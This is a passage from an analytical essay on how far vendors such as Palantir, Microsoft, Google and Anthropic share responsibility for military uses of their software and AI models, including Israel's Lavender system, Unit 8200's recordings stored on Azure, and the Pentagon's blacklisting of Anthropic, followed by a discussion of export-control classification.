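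It doesn't explain the denial about prediction, however. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, a colonel who headed Unit 8200's data science centre described a system that found "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants. +972 Magazine obtained a recording. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that the army had used the system in May 2021 to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads. He did not name Lavender, and he stressed that people make the final decisions. But he was describing a prediction, and with pride, so his lecture is better evidence of whether the system made predictions than the anonymous interviews or the later denial.

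Elliott also cites the pace of the bombing. The Israeli air force announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and he estimates that perhaps ten military lawyers were available to review them at any one time. Cox, a former military lawyer, replied beneath the article that not every target needs a lawyer's review, and that scholars should be more wary of unnamed sources. The figures suggest haste, but they are weak evidence about Lavender because those 100 hours ended well before the army approved its general use, according to the officers.

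### From a table of people to a list of targets

Suppose an analyst has a spreadsheet with one row for each of the 20,000 adults in a town and columns for their phones, addresses and contacts. At this stage the spreadsheet contains no recommendations, and a reader who wants to know about someone has to read that person's row and interpret it.

The analyst then adds a column with a formula that gives points for each suspicious characteristic, sorts the rows by total and colours every row above 80 red. Excel can do this in a few minutes, but the analyst has decided what counts as evidence, how much each item weighs and how much is enough. If a commander tells staff to act on red rows, the colour becomes a recommendation, and it is close to a decision if nobody looks at the other columns.

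In the table below, 600 of the town's adults are militants. The numbers are invented.

| Lowest score marked | People marked | Militants | Wrongly marked | Share wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 150 | 144 | 6 | 4% |
| 80 | 400 | 360 | 40 | 10% |
| 70 | 700 | 490 | 210 | 30% |
| 60 | 1,200 | 560 | 640 | 53% |

With the threshold at 80, the error rate is 10 percent and 40 people are on the list by mistake. If the commander lowers the threshold to 70 to get more targets, the list gains 300 people, 170 of whom are not militants. The formula and the data stay the same. An officer who called the system "90 percent accurate" would be quoting a true result for the threshold of 80, but it would not apply to the new list.

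If Lavender's reported error rate held for all 37,000 people it marked, about 3,700 were marked wrongly. The real number could easily have been higher. The army sometimes lowered the threshold for marking someone, and +972 Magazine's article gives no sign that the army repeated its sample test each time. The article also describes the test as measuring "affiliation with Hamas", which is broader than membership of its military wing. A clerk in a Hamas-run ministry is affiliated with Hamas but is normally a civilian under the law of war, so a checker could have counted marking the clerk as correct. One source said the training data had included civil defence workers.

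"Ninety percent accurate" can also describe a much worse program, one that misjudges a tenth of the militants and a tenth of the other adults in the invented town. It would mark 540 of the 600 militants and 1,940 of the 19,400 other adults, so more than three-quarters of the people on its list would be there by mistake. This calculation does not apply to Lavender, because its reported error rate is the share of marked people who were wrongly marked. But buyers should ask a vendor who quotes such a figure which meaning applies.

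Properly checking the 37,000 people on the list would have been slow but possible. At 20 seconds each, one officer could get through them in about 206 hours. At an hour each, a hundred analysts working eight-hour days would have needed about 46 days. The army could have taken that time or struck fewer people. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, which makes the time spent on each check more important.

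A spreadsheet may well be able to perform each of Lavender's operations, but the score, the threshold and the order to rely on them still made targets of people listed in it. Calling Lavender a database doesn't shift any responsibility either, because according to the officers Unit 8200 set the criteria, so the Israeli state both made the tool and used it. Where an outside company is involved, its responsibility depends on which part it supplied. A company that designed the score would have helped to choose the targets, whereas one that sold the army an empty table would be in the same position as a spreadsheet vendor.

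### Palantir's denial and its other work for Israel

Some critics have suggested that Palantir was such a company. In its letter of April 2025, Palantir denied any involvement with Lavender and denied developing the Gospel, a related Israeli tool that marks buildings. It wrote that both existed before its partnership with Israel's defence ministry, which Bloomberg reported in January 2024. The dates are consistent with that account, since the colonel dated a system of this kind to 2021 and the officers described Lavender's heaviest use in late 2023. They don't prove the denial, because Palantir says it was already working in Israel before October 2023, but +972 Magazine's investigation gives no reason to doubt it.

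The letter contains much less detail about the work Palantir does for Israel. The company says it is "proud to support Israeli defense and national security missions in other programs and contexts", but it doesn't name them. It complains about reports that it supplies the Israeli military with target identification and strike workflows on a large scale, but its specific denials concern Lavender, the Gospel and TITAN, an American army system that it says has no connection with its work in the region. That leaves open whether Palantir does other targeting work for Israel. Outsiders can't say how responsible the company is for the ministry's use of its products without knowing which ones the ministry uses or whether Palantir adapted them.

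### Unit 8200's recordings on Azure

More is known about Microsoft's work for Israel because documents were leaked. In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, from a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, reported that Unit 8200 had stored recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. The unit's own servers had held the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, but with Azure it could keep almost everybody's. Several people involved said the aim was to store "a million calls an hour".

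The project began in late 2021, when Yossi Sariel, then the unit's commander, met Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. According to the investigation, Nadella supported creating a separate, customised area within Azure for the unit. Microsoft engineers, some of whom had served in Unit 8200, then worked with the unit daily. By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though the documents don't show how much of it belonged to Unit 8200.

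Three Israeli intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Others said the project had saved Israeli lives by picking up people who talked of carrying out attacks. The article does not connect the recordings with Lavender, although an archive of a whole population's calls is the kind of data a scoring system needs.

Accounts differ on what Microsoft knew. A spokesperson said that the company had worked with the unit on cybersecurity and had never been aware that it was storing civilians' calls, and that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the meeting. An intelligence source thought that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary must have guessed, because the unit had told them that it was out of storage space and that the files were audio.

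The customised area is weaker evidence against Microsoft than it sounds. The spokesperson pointed out that shops, banks and other governments also get special security protections, and a bank might want a segregated area too. Storing years of other people's phone calls is more unusual, because a bank doesn't usually need to do that. Engineers who dealt every day with an eavesdropping agency had good reason to ask what the audio was.

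### What Microsoft switched off and what it left

In May 2025, before these reports, Microsoft announced that its first review had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza (Microsoft, 2025). For that review, it had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and hired an outside firm. After the August investigation, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct a second review.

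On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2025), told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the new review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's reporting, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled certain subscriptions, including storage and AI services used by one unit. After the August article, the IDF had told +972 Magazine that Microsoft had never helped it store or process data. Microsoft's own records now contradicted this denial.

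Microsoft relied on its standard terms of service, which forbid customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The terms include an Acceptable Use Policy and an AI code of conduct that requires human oversight and access controls. In May the company had said these rules also prohibit any use that "inflicts harm on individuals or organizations". Read literally, that would rule out planning even a lawful airstrike. The September decision was narrower, and Microsoft has left it unclear whether a targeting cell that used Azure within the law of war would break the rules.

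Microsoft kept most of its relationship with the ministry. It still provides software, professional services, cloud computing and AI, including translation, and Smith said the decision would not affect Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel. Access Now, a digital-rights group, complains that the company hasn't disclosed which services it suspended and which are still active. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the unit could do the same work through another account.

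The decision also came late. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a republished Guardian report, says Unit 8200 had apparently moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, about seven weeks before Microsoft's announcement. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the IDF responded to the Guardian's questions about this.

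If the move went ahead, it supports the argument that someone else would have supplied the tool. So does a source's claim to +972 Magazine that buying servers would have cost the unit much less than renting Microsoft's. But Amazon could use the same excuse by pointing to Microsoft, and if every cloud company reasoned this way, their terms would restrain nobody. Sariel also believed that military servers alone could not hold everything he wanted to keep, so Microsoft may have made the project possible years earlier.

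### Installed software and cloud services

An army can run Excel on its own computers without an internet connection. Microsoft knows that it sold the licences, but it said in May 2025 that it can't see how customers use software on their own servers and devices, nor can it see the Israeli government's cloud operations with other providers. Its finding of "no evidence" therefore covered only part of what the Israeli defence ministry did with its products.

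Azure runs on Microsoft's machines. The company must measure each customer's storage and computing use to bill for it, and it can disable a subscription without anyone's help. Lawfare calls this power a "kill switch" and argues that it brings new responsibilities. Critics of Unit 8200 wanted Microsoft to use this kind of power. Louis Mosley's assurance that NATO's version of Maven has no such switch was meant for allies who feared it.

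Microsoft could see the ministry's storage bill, but Smith wrote that nobody had opened the ministry's content at any point in the review, which used financial records, internal documents and staff messages instead. He thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft's privacy commitments prevented it from obtaining. Those commitments applied to files on Azure, and Microsoft had no way to see what happened on the army's own computers.

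That promise is worth keeping. A hospital should be able to rent storage without Microsoft's staff reading patients' records, and a supplier that searched every customer's files for wrongdoing would be running a surveillance system. But the promise also means that a customer can break the rules for years until a journalist finds out. A supplier can reduce that risk without reading customers' files. When an intelligence agency asks for thousands of terabytes, for example, the supplier can ask what the storage is for, put the answer in the contract and refuse to expand the account if the answer is evasive.

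Customers can keep Excel spreadsheets on their own computers or on Microsoft's servers. A target list in an online spreadsheet has the same rows and formulas as one on a disconnected laptop, but Microsoft can suspend the account that holds the online version. Comparing a product with a spreadsheet is therefore little help in judging the vendor's control unless one knows where the software runs.

Microsoft's conduct also counts against the view that a vendor of general-purpose software has no responsibility for downstream use. Microsoft had not designed Azure for surveillance, and the customer had chosen what to store, but the company still treated its terms and what it had learned as reasons to stop part of the service. It admitted no complicity, and pressure from employees and investors may have mattered as much as principle. But it could not have enforced its terms while maintaining that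 the use was purely the customer's business. Smith wrote that "Microsoft is not a government or a country" and inferred that it could decide what to sell, whereas Alex Karp of Palantir infers from much the same fact that companies should defer to governments.

### The end of the inquiry and new complaints

In June 2026 Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* declared the matter closed. Covington's factual findings had not changed since September. Microsoft promised stricter human rights checks before it signs national security contracts, and further reviews when a project or the political situation changes. It also opened a channel for employees to report suspected misuse anonymously. Citing the UN Guiding Principles, the company accepted that it may contribute to harm, or be linked to it, through its customers.

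One of the promised changes concerns employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments. Davies and Abraham (2026) explain in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* that senior people at Microsoft worried that some staff in Israel had not been fully open with headquarters about what they knew of Unit 8200's work, and that the inquiry looked at whether these staff had felt torn between the company and the army. An engineer in Tel Aviv may know what a customer is storing while the people who enforce the terms in Seattle do not, and a clearance may forbid the engineer to tell them. A company that arranges its work this way should not be excused much by its headquarters' ignorance.

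The five-page summary doesn't mention that the head of Microsoft's Israeli business left around the same time, after what local media described as a controversy over breaches of the company's code of ethics. The Decoder also objects that nobody examined the contents of the military's data, which leaves open whether the recordings helped to select targets. In May, EFF, Amnesty International and other groups had asked Microsoft to publish the inquiry's findings and suspend business tied to serious abuses, but the summary fell well short of that.

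Two further complaints followed on 7 December 2026. Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft's Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026) announced that a coalition of legal groups had sent Microsoft a second warning that its remaining Israeli contracts were probably contributing to violations of international law. Although the warning isn't a ruling, it affects whether Microsoft can later claim it didn't know about the possible violations.

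The other complaint went to the Dutch data-protection authority, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app*. It concerns Al Munasseq, an application that Palestinians must use to request Israeli permits to work, get medical care or visit family. The groups cite a whistleblower's records as evidence that Microsoft's Dutch servers handle the application's security and log-ins. Microsoft should be able to check that claim without reading any permit requests, because the claim is about its own servers.

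## Google, Anthropic and limits on military use of general-purpose AI

Microsoft enforced its terms against Unit 8200 only after journalists reported what the unit kept on Azure. Google and Anthropic also make general-purpose products that became part of a military targeting system. Google left Project Maven because its staff objected, then returned to military work years later. Anthropic wrote limits into its terms from the start, and the Pentagon blacklisted the company when it refused to drop two of them.

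### Google's exit from Maven and its return

Google joined Project Maven in 2017 and supplied image-recognition software, built with tools it also gave away to the public, to help analysts pick out vehicles and other objects in drone video. The company called the work non-offensive because the software only flagged images for a person to review. Thousands of employees disagreed, and in the spring of 2018 they signed a letter asking Google to leave Maven and promise never to build technology for war. Finding a target is the first step of the kill chain, and the employees could see that the later steps led to an attack, though Google was right that flagging a truck is a long way from bombing it.

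In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it ran out the next year. Days later it published AI principles that included a pledge not to build weapons, or other technologies whose main purpose or use is to injure people. The pledge still allowed a wide range of military uses, because injury isn't the main purpose of a cloud service or a language model, even if one customer plans strikes with it. Google also said that it would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

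The military kept using algorithms that Google had developed in Maven after the company left the project. Declining to renew a contract doesn't usually let a supplier take back working software it has already delivered. Google remained partly responsible for what those algorithms did, but it had given up whatever influence the contract gave it over their use.

In February 2025 Google dropped the pledge, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help them with national security. By July Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all had new Pentagon contracts. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. Each contract was worth up to $200 million, and the companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes from logistics to "warfighting".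 Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told Biddle that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on surveillance and targeting. A company that builds military prototypes to order has adapted its product for the customer, so for this work none of the four can claim to be in the same position as a spreadsheet vendor.

Google's language model, Gemini, also powers GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI portal. Constantin's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (2026) reports that the portal's daily users rose from 80,000 at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million six months later. Most of them are presumably drafting emails and summarising documents, and Google bears little responsibility for such uses. Classified networks are different because staff plan operations on them. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the military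 use Gemini for classified work. Sina's *谷歌与美国防部达成AI合作* (2026), a repost of a report by the Japanese news agency Kyodo, describes an agreement that covers lawful military uses but excludes mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Neither side had published the details, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the exclusions bound the Pentagon or only stated its intentions.

Google's staff objected again in 2026, with less success than in 2018, when protesters helped to end a contract. Google had already withdrawn the promise they might have held it to, and its main competitors were also selling to the Pentagon. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, opposed the deal from inside the company. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he recalls that senior managers insisted Google wouldn't give in, that Google then quietly signed, and that DeepMind's head, Demis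 Hassabis, maintained that the AI principles "haven't changed". Collins (2026), in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, reports that a Google director also left over the Pentagon contracts. In October, EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* reported that two more researchers had left.

### A survey of AI companies

People who protest or resign may not be typical of the industry. Andrew Bowne, a lawyer serving in the American armed forces, surveyed business decision-makers at AI firms for his doctoral thesis, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (2023, available online since October 2025). The firms varied in size, age, location and experience of Pentagon work. He then interviewed some of the respondents about why they had answered as they did. He concluded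 that the industry sees the Pentagon as an attractive customer, and that contract law and procurement practice are among the most significant obstacles to working with it.

Bowne calls AI the quintessential dual-use technology, but he didn't assume that his respondents would view all military uses the same way. In his survey, he asked whether they trusted the Pentagon to use AI ethically and, separately, whether they were comfortable with the Pentagon using their own technology for lethal purposes. A firm could answer yes to the first question and no to the second if, for example, it trusts the generals but knows how often its model makes mistakes.

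The thesis has some limits as evidence about the present dispute. Bowne did his research between 2019 and early 2023, before language models reached classified networks, and firms that dislike the Pentagon may have been less willing to take part in a study by one of its officers. He also wanted to help the Pentagon attract suppliers. His finding about contracts is still interesting because the Pentagon lost one of its main AI suppliers in 2026 over a contract term. But the supplier objected to what the term would permit, so a faster or simpler procurement process would not have removed the objection.

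### What Anthropic's terms allowed

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's language model, in 2024, and Palantir announced that November that it would bring the model to classified networks. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through Anthropic's partners. In July the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement, one of the four that Biddle describes. Anthropic had therefore adapted a general product for national security users and knew in broad terms what they did.

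Anthropic set its limits in a usage policy, a document in which customers agree not to use a product in certain ways. The Pentagon's partners agreed to a looser policy than ordinary customers did. The table combines the court's description with *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive.

| Military use | Position under Anthropic's terms |
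|---|---|
| Analysing foreign intelligence | Allowed |
| Certain kinds of intelligence collection | Allowed |
| Offensive cyber operations | Allowed |
| Operational planning, modelling and simulation | In use, with Anthropic's public approval |
| Proposing or ranking targets for a person to approve | Not named, but outside both prohibitions |
| Weapons that select and attack targets with no human in the loop | Forbidden |
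| Mass surveillance of Americans | Forbidden |

The row about proposing targets matters most here, because news reports have named targeting support among Claude's uses. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans out of the loop entirely, and called partially autonomous ones "vital to the defense of democracy". Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) says that the company supported every lawful national security use apart from the two exceptions. An officer could therefore have Claude summarise the reports on the flatbed truck, or even suggest striking it, without breaking Anthropic's terms, as long as a person made the decision.

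These limits are narrow. Amodei ruled out fully autonomous weapons because he considered today's models too unreliable to select and attack targets by themselves. But an unreliable model isn't much safer with an officer who has 72 seconds per target and accepts whatever appears on the screen. Anthropic could also have asked for a minimum standard of human review, but that would have taken it much closer to supervising operations, which the Pentagon soon accused it of wanting to do.

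The surveillance limit protected only Americans. It would not have applied if an American agency had recorded a foreign population's telephone calls, as Unit 8200 recorded Palestinians' calls, and used Claude to search them. Microsoft, by contrast, considered similar conduct a breach of its own terms.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked the company to remove every restriction and accept a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

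Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive who was there, whose account is undisputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel a company to supply what it needs. Amodei refused on 26 February. He pointed out that the two threats were contradictory, since the first implied that Claude endangered national security and the second that Claude was essential to it.

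The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had been negotiating a contract with Amodei, emailed him about the latest draft, "I think we are very close here." Officials who really feared that Anthropic would sabotage their systems are unlikely to have been finishing a contract with it.

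An "any lawful use" clause writes the toolmaker's argument into a contract. The supplier hands over the model, the customer's lawyers decide what the law permits, and the supplier has no further say. The clause therefore restrains the customer only as much as the law does. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, which discusses similar terms that OpenAI accepted, reports that readers who had studied national security law thought the rules on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons had wide loopholes, and that the Pentagon could change many of those rules whenever it liked. OpenAI's head of national security replied that the company had meant the law as it stood at the time of the contract. As an example of a loophole, Amodei said that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that a language model could assemble them into a picture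 of anyone's life.

### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon had a serious case, since voters choose the president and Congress makes the laws that bind the military, while Dario Amodei is unelected. Palantir has also argued that companies should defer to elected governments. On this view, a supplier that disagrees with a lawful use should argue for changing the law. Thayer (2026), writing in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* for a think tank close to the Trump administration, stresses the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a vendor keeps control over lawful uses of critical software.

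Michael gave an example of this worry in a court declaration. He recalled a meeting on 4 December 2025 at which Anthropic's leaders said that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. If a hundred small drones are approaching a ship, and its defences can stop them only if software chooses which to shoot first, the captain should not have to call Anthropic or guess whether the company would count those defences as a fully autonomous weapon.

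Amodei answered part of this in a January email to Michael. He wrote that the proposed limits came from an understanding of "how these particular models behave" and did not second-guess the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. He also offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models reliable enough for autonomous weapons, but he says it did not accept. He offered to help it move to another supplier as well.

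This answer works better for weapons than for surveillance. Anthropic did argue that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but Amodei's main objection was that mass surveillance is incompatible with democratic values and that the law hasn't caught up. That is a political judgement, and the Pentagon could fairly reply that Congress should make it. A company may still refuse to sell for political reasons, as Palantir did when it declined to bid for work on the British digital identity scheme. The government remains free to buy elsewhere or build its own system.

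The complaint that Anthropic had a veto was also exaggerated. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California ruling, found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. Anthropic's limits were contract terms that the software did not enforce, so the captain could have fired first and argued about the terms afterwards.

These arguments support Anthropic's right to refuse and the Pentagon's right to take its business elsewhere, but not the order that contractors cut all ties with the company. An elected government needs the freedom to choose its suppliers, and Judge Lin wrote that nobody disputed the Pentagon's right to do so. Punishing a supplier that rejects a contract term requires further justification, and two courts disagreed about whether the government had it.

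### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. The first statute lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems if an "adversary" may use the supplier's products to sabotage them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked the designation under this statute in March, and on 27 August it ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memorandum by Michael, which warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Judge Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it. She also noted that officials were still discussing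 how to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, for cybersecurity.

Challenges under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the court declined to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in keeping Claude in its systems.

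The judges disagreed about what a supply-chain risk is. The 2018 act refers to those who "sabotage", "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise manipulate" a system. Anthropic argued that this meant hostile states and other bad actors. The majority held that bad motives weren't necessary and that Anthropic's conduct was what mattered. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the act covered deceptive subversion, and she warned that under the majority's reading a contractor becomes a risk merely for being willing to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) sets out both readings. It comes from CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Henderson's reading seems more natural, because stating limits openly in a contract is quite unlike sabotage.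 The majority's best reason was that judges should defer to the Pentagon on national security.

The ruling affects other suppliers too. NYU Stern advised Palantir to write forbidden uses into its contracts, with a right to terminate. A vendor that put such terms in a Pentagon contract, and meant to enforce them, could now be excluded as a security risk. A vendor takes less commercial risk by saying, as Louis Mosley did, that how the customer uses the software is "not our role".

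On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. In early December the court had not yet decided, so Anthropic had a judgment in its favour under one statute but remained excluded under the other. The Pentagon showed no sign of relenting. In September a senior Pentagon official had reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

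### Usage policies and responsibility

A usage policy divides responsibility before anything goes wrong. If the Pentagon had put Claude in charge of a fully autonomous weapon and the weapon had killed the truck's driver, Anthropic could have shown that it had warned against this use, prohibited it and explained why, so the Pentagon could hardly have claimed that nobody told it the model was unsuitable.

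The protection is weaker than it looks because Anthropic could not check whether the customer was complying. Claude Gov recorded risk scores for users' prompts, but Anthropic had no access to them. A supplier in this position can still ask the Pentagon's inspector general to state each year that nobody has used the model for a forbidden purpose. Without any check, the policy mainly protects the supplier's reputation.

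A supplier also takes on some responsibility for the uses it knowingly allows. Anthropic approved of Claude's use in operational planning and knew the military was using it for that, so it can't treat errors there as solely the customer's responsibility. If Claude summarised forty reports and left out the one that mentioned drainpipes, Anthropic would have to answer for how well it had tested such summaries and what it had told the Pentagon about their failures. This responsibility need not make Anthropic complicit in Lepora and Goodin's sense, because knowing that a customer plans strikes falls well short of knowing that a particular strike is unlawful.

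An "any lawful use" clause takes away only a supplier's contractual right to object to a lawful use. The supplier remains responsible for designing the model and for deciding to sell it, knowing roughly where it fails.

### What the refusals achieved

Google's refusal in 2018 did not stop Maven or noticeably slow it. Palantir took on the work, and eight years later the Maven Smart System was helping to strike more than 1,000 targets in a day. The refusal kept Google out of it for several years, which mattered to employees who did not want to take part. It may also have made things worse by the protesters' own standards, since the job went to a company with fewer doubts about it, though nobody can know whether Google would have built a more cautious system.

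Anthropic's refusal had little immediate effect on the war in Iran, which began the day after Trump's order. The military could keep using Claude during the phase-out period. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, for AI on classified networks. By June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil at the end of August.

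Replacing Claude took the Pentagon months of testing, and Hegseth had considered forcing Anthropic to keep supplying it, so the model was not as interchangeable as paper. That weakens what otherwise looks like a strong case for the argument that someone else will always supply the tool. Anthropic's refusal also made the two limits a public issue. If Kyodo's account is right, Google's agreement excludes the same two uses that the Pentagon had refused to let Anthropic exclude, so either the Pentagon gave way a little or Google accepted wording that it can't enforce.

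The first explanation would be a real but modest achievement for Anthropic. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, so it would give up little for now by excluding them. Anthropic told the appeals court that the designation could cost it contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Any other supplier considering a limit will have noticed that risk. Neither of Anthropic's limits would have required anyone to check whether the building in Minab was still a barracks.

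## Export lists and trials of suppliers

Anthropic tried to limit the use of its model by contract, but the Pentagon was free to reject the terms. Two bodies of law apply to suppliers regardless of their contracts. Export control law classifies products before they leave a country, mostly by what their makers designed them to do. The law on accomplices applies after a crime and depends on how much a supplier helped and what it knew or wanted. A supplier cannot satisfy either body of law just by pointing out that the customer chose how to use the product.

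### Dual-use and "specially designed"

A Kenyan bill, *The Strategic Goods Control Bill, 2026* (2026), defines a dual-use good as an item, software or technology that people can use "for both civil and military applications", or that could help with weapons of mass destruction. This definition is broad enough to include spreadsheets and pencils. In practice governments mostly control the goods they have put on a list, so an item can fit the definition without being controlled.

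Many of these lists follow the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which some forty states maintain one list of sensitive civilian goods and another of munitions. Each state writes the lists into its own law and issues its own licences. Export lawyers usually use "dual-use" to mean goods on the first list, such as certain lasers, machine tools and encryption products. The European Union's *List of Dual-Use Items* refers exporters to separate military lists for goods "designed or modified for military use". A company that modifies a civilian product for an army may therefore move it from the dual-use list to a military one.

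Whether an export list covers a product often depends on the words "specially designed". The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Munitions List* (2022) includes smooth-bore guns "specially designed for military use", so whether it covers such a gun depends on the maker's purpose. It also includes fully automatic smooth-bore guns, whatever the maker intended. The words "specially designed" can also exempt products, such as handguns specially designed to slaughter livestock or tranquillise animals.

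Software has its own entry, ML21. The 2009 wording of the European Union's version, the *List of Defence-Related Products*, covers software "specially designed or modified" for developing, producing or using listed military equipment. It also names particular kinds of software, including programs that simulate military operations and software specially designed for "Command, Communications, Control and Intelligence" applications. Software can fall under the entry without firing a weapon or choosing a target.

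In the United States, the State Department administers the US Munitions List, and the Commerce Department handles most other exports, including dual-use goods and some less sensitive military ones. Under the *Code of Federal Regulations*, an exporter first checks whether the Munitions List covers the product for a reason other than being "specially designed". If it does, the exporter can skip the definition of that term.

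The American definition has two steps. The first covers a product if its developers gave it properties that are peculiarly responsible for a function on the list. It also covers software for use in or with a military item on the list. The second step exempts some parts and software, including software that the developer made for both military and civilian equipment, or for no particular equipment. To rely on either of these two exceptions, a company needs records from the time of development, because a product built for an army doesn't qualify if the company finds civilian uses for it only when it wants to export it.

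### A spreadsheet and a targeting application

A mass-market spreadsheet such as Excel would almost certainly stay off the munitions lists, because Microsoft did not design it for armies and making ordinary tables isn't a military function. The General Software Note in the dual-use lists, which Global Affairs Canada reproduces in its export guide, also exempts software that is "generally available to the public". In practice, this means that anyone can buy it from a shop or website and install it without much help from the supplier. Encryption has separate rules, and Excel can encrypt files, so exporters would probably put it in a lightly controlled category for mass-market products with that feature.

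An officer who types a target list into Excel doesn't change the program's export classification, even if the file is secret, because it is the same program an accountant uses. If a consultant adds code that ranks aircraft and writes strike messages in a military format, that code is a separate product and could well count as software specially designed for command and intelligence. Excel itself would keep its civilian status.

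Palantir's Target Workbench would probably belong on a military list. Its board of cards and columns could handle invoices, but the product also links to programs that match targets with weapons and sends messages to systems at the front, which are command and intelligence functions. The US Munitions List covers command, control and intelligence systems specially designed to integrate or employ certain listed weapons, so whether it covers Target Workbench would depend partly on which weapons the product connects to. The product also fails the General Software Note's condition that users can install the software without substantial support from the supplier if the customer needs the vendor's engineers to connect its data.

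Foundry, the layer Palantir developed for commercial customers, is more likely to count as civilian. Records of Palantir's work for oil companies and hospitals would be good evidence that it developed Foundry for general use. Gotham is a harder case because Palantir has advertised that intelligence and defence staff helped design its product, which could weaken a claim that the software is civilian.

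These are only probable classifications. Companies usually classify their own products, and an American exporter in doubt can ask the State Department for a ruling, known as a commodity jurisdiction determination. Officials might classify the Maven Smart System as one product, or classify its general data tools separately from its targeting functions. They would need technical details that aren't in a brochure. Classification matters mainly for sales to NATO, Poland and other foreign customers, because a sale to the Pentagon for use at home isn't an export.

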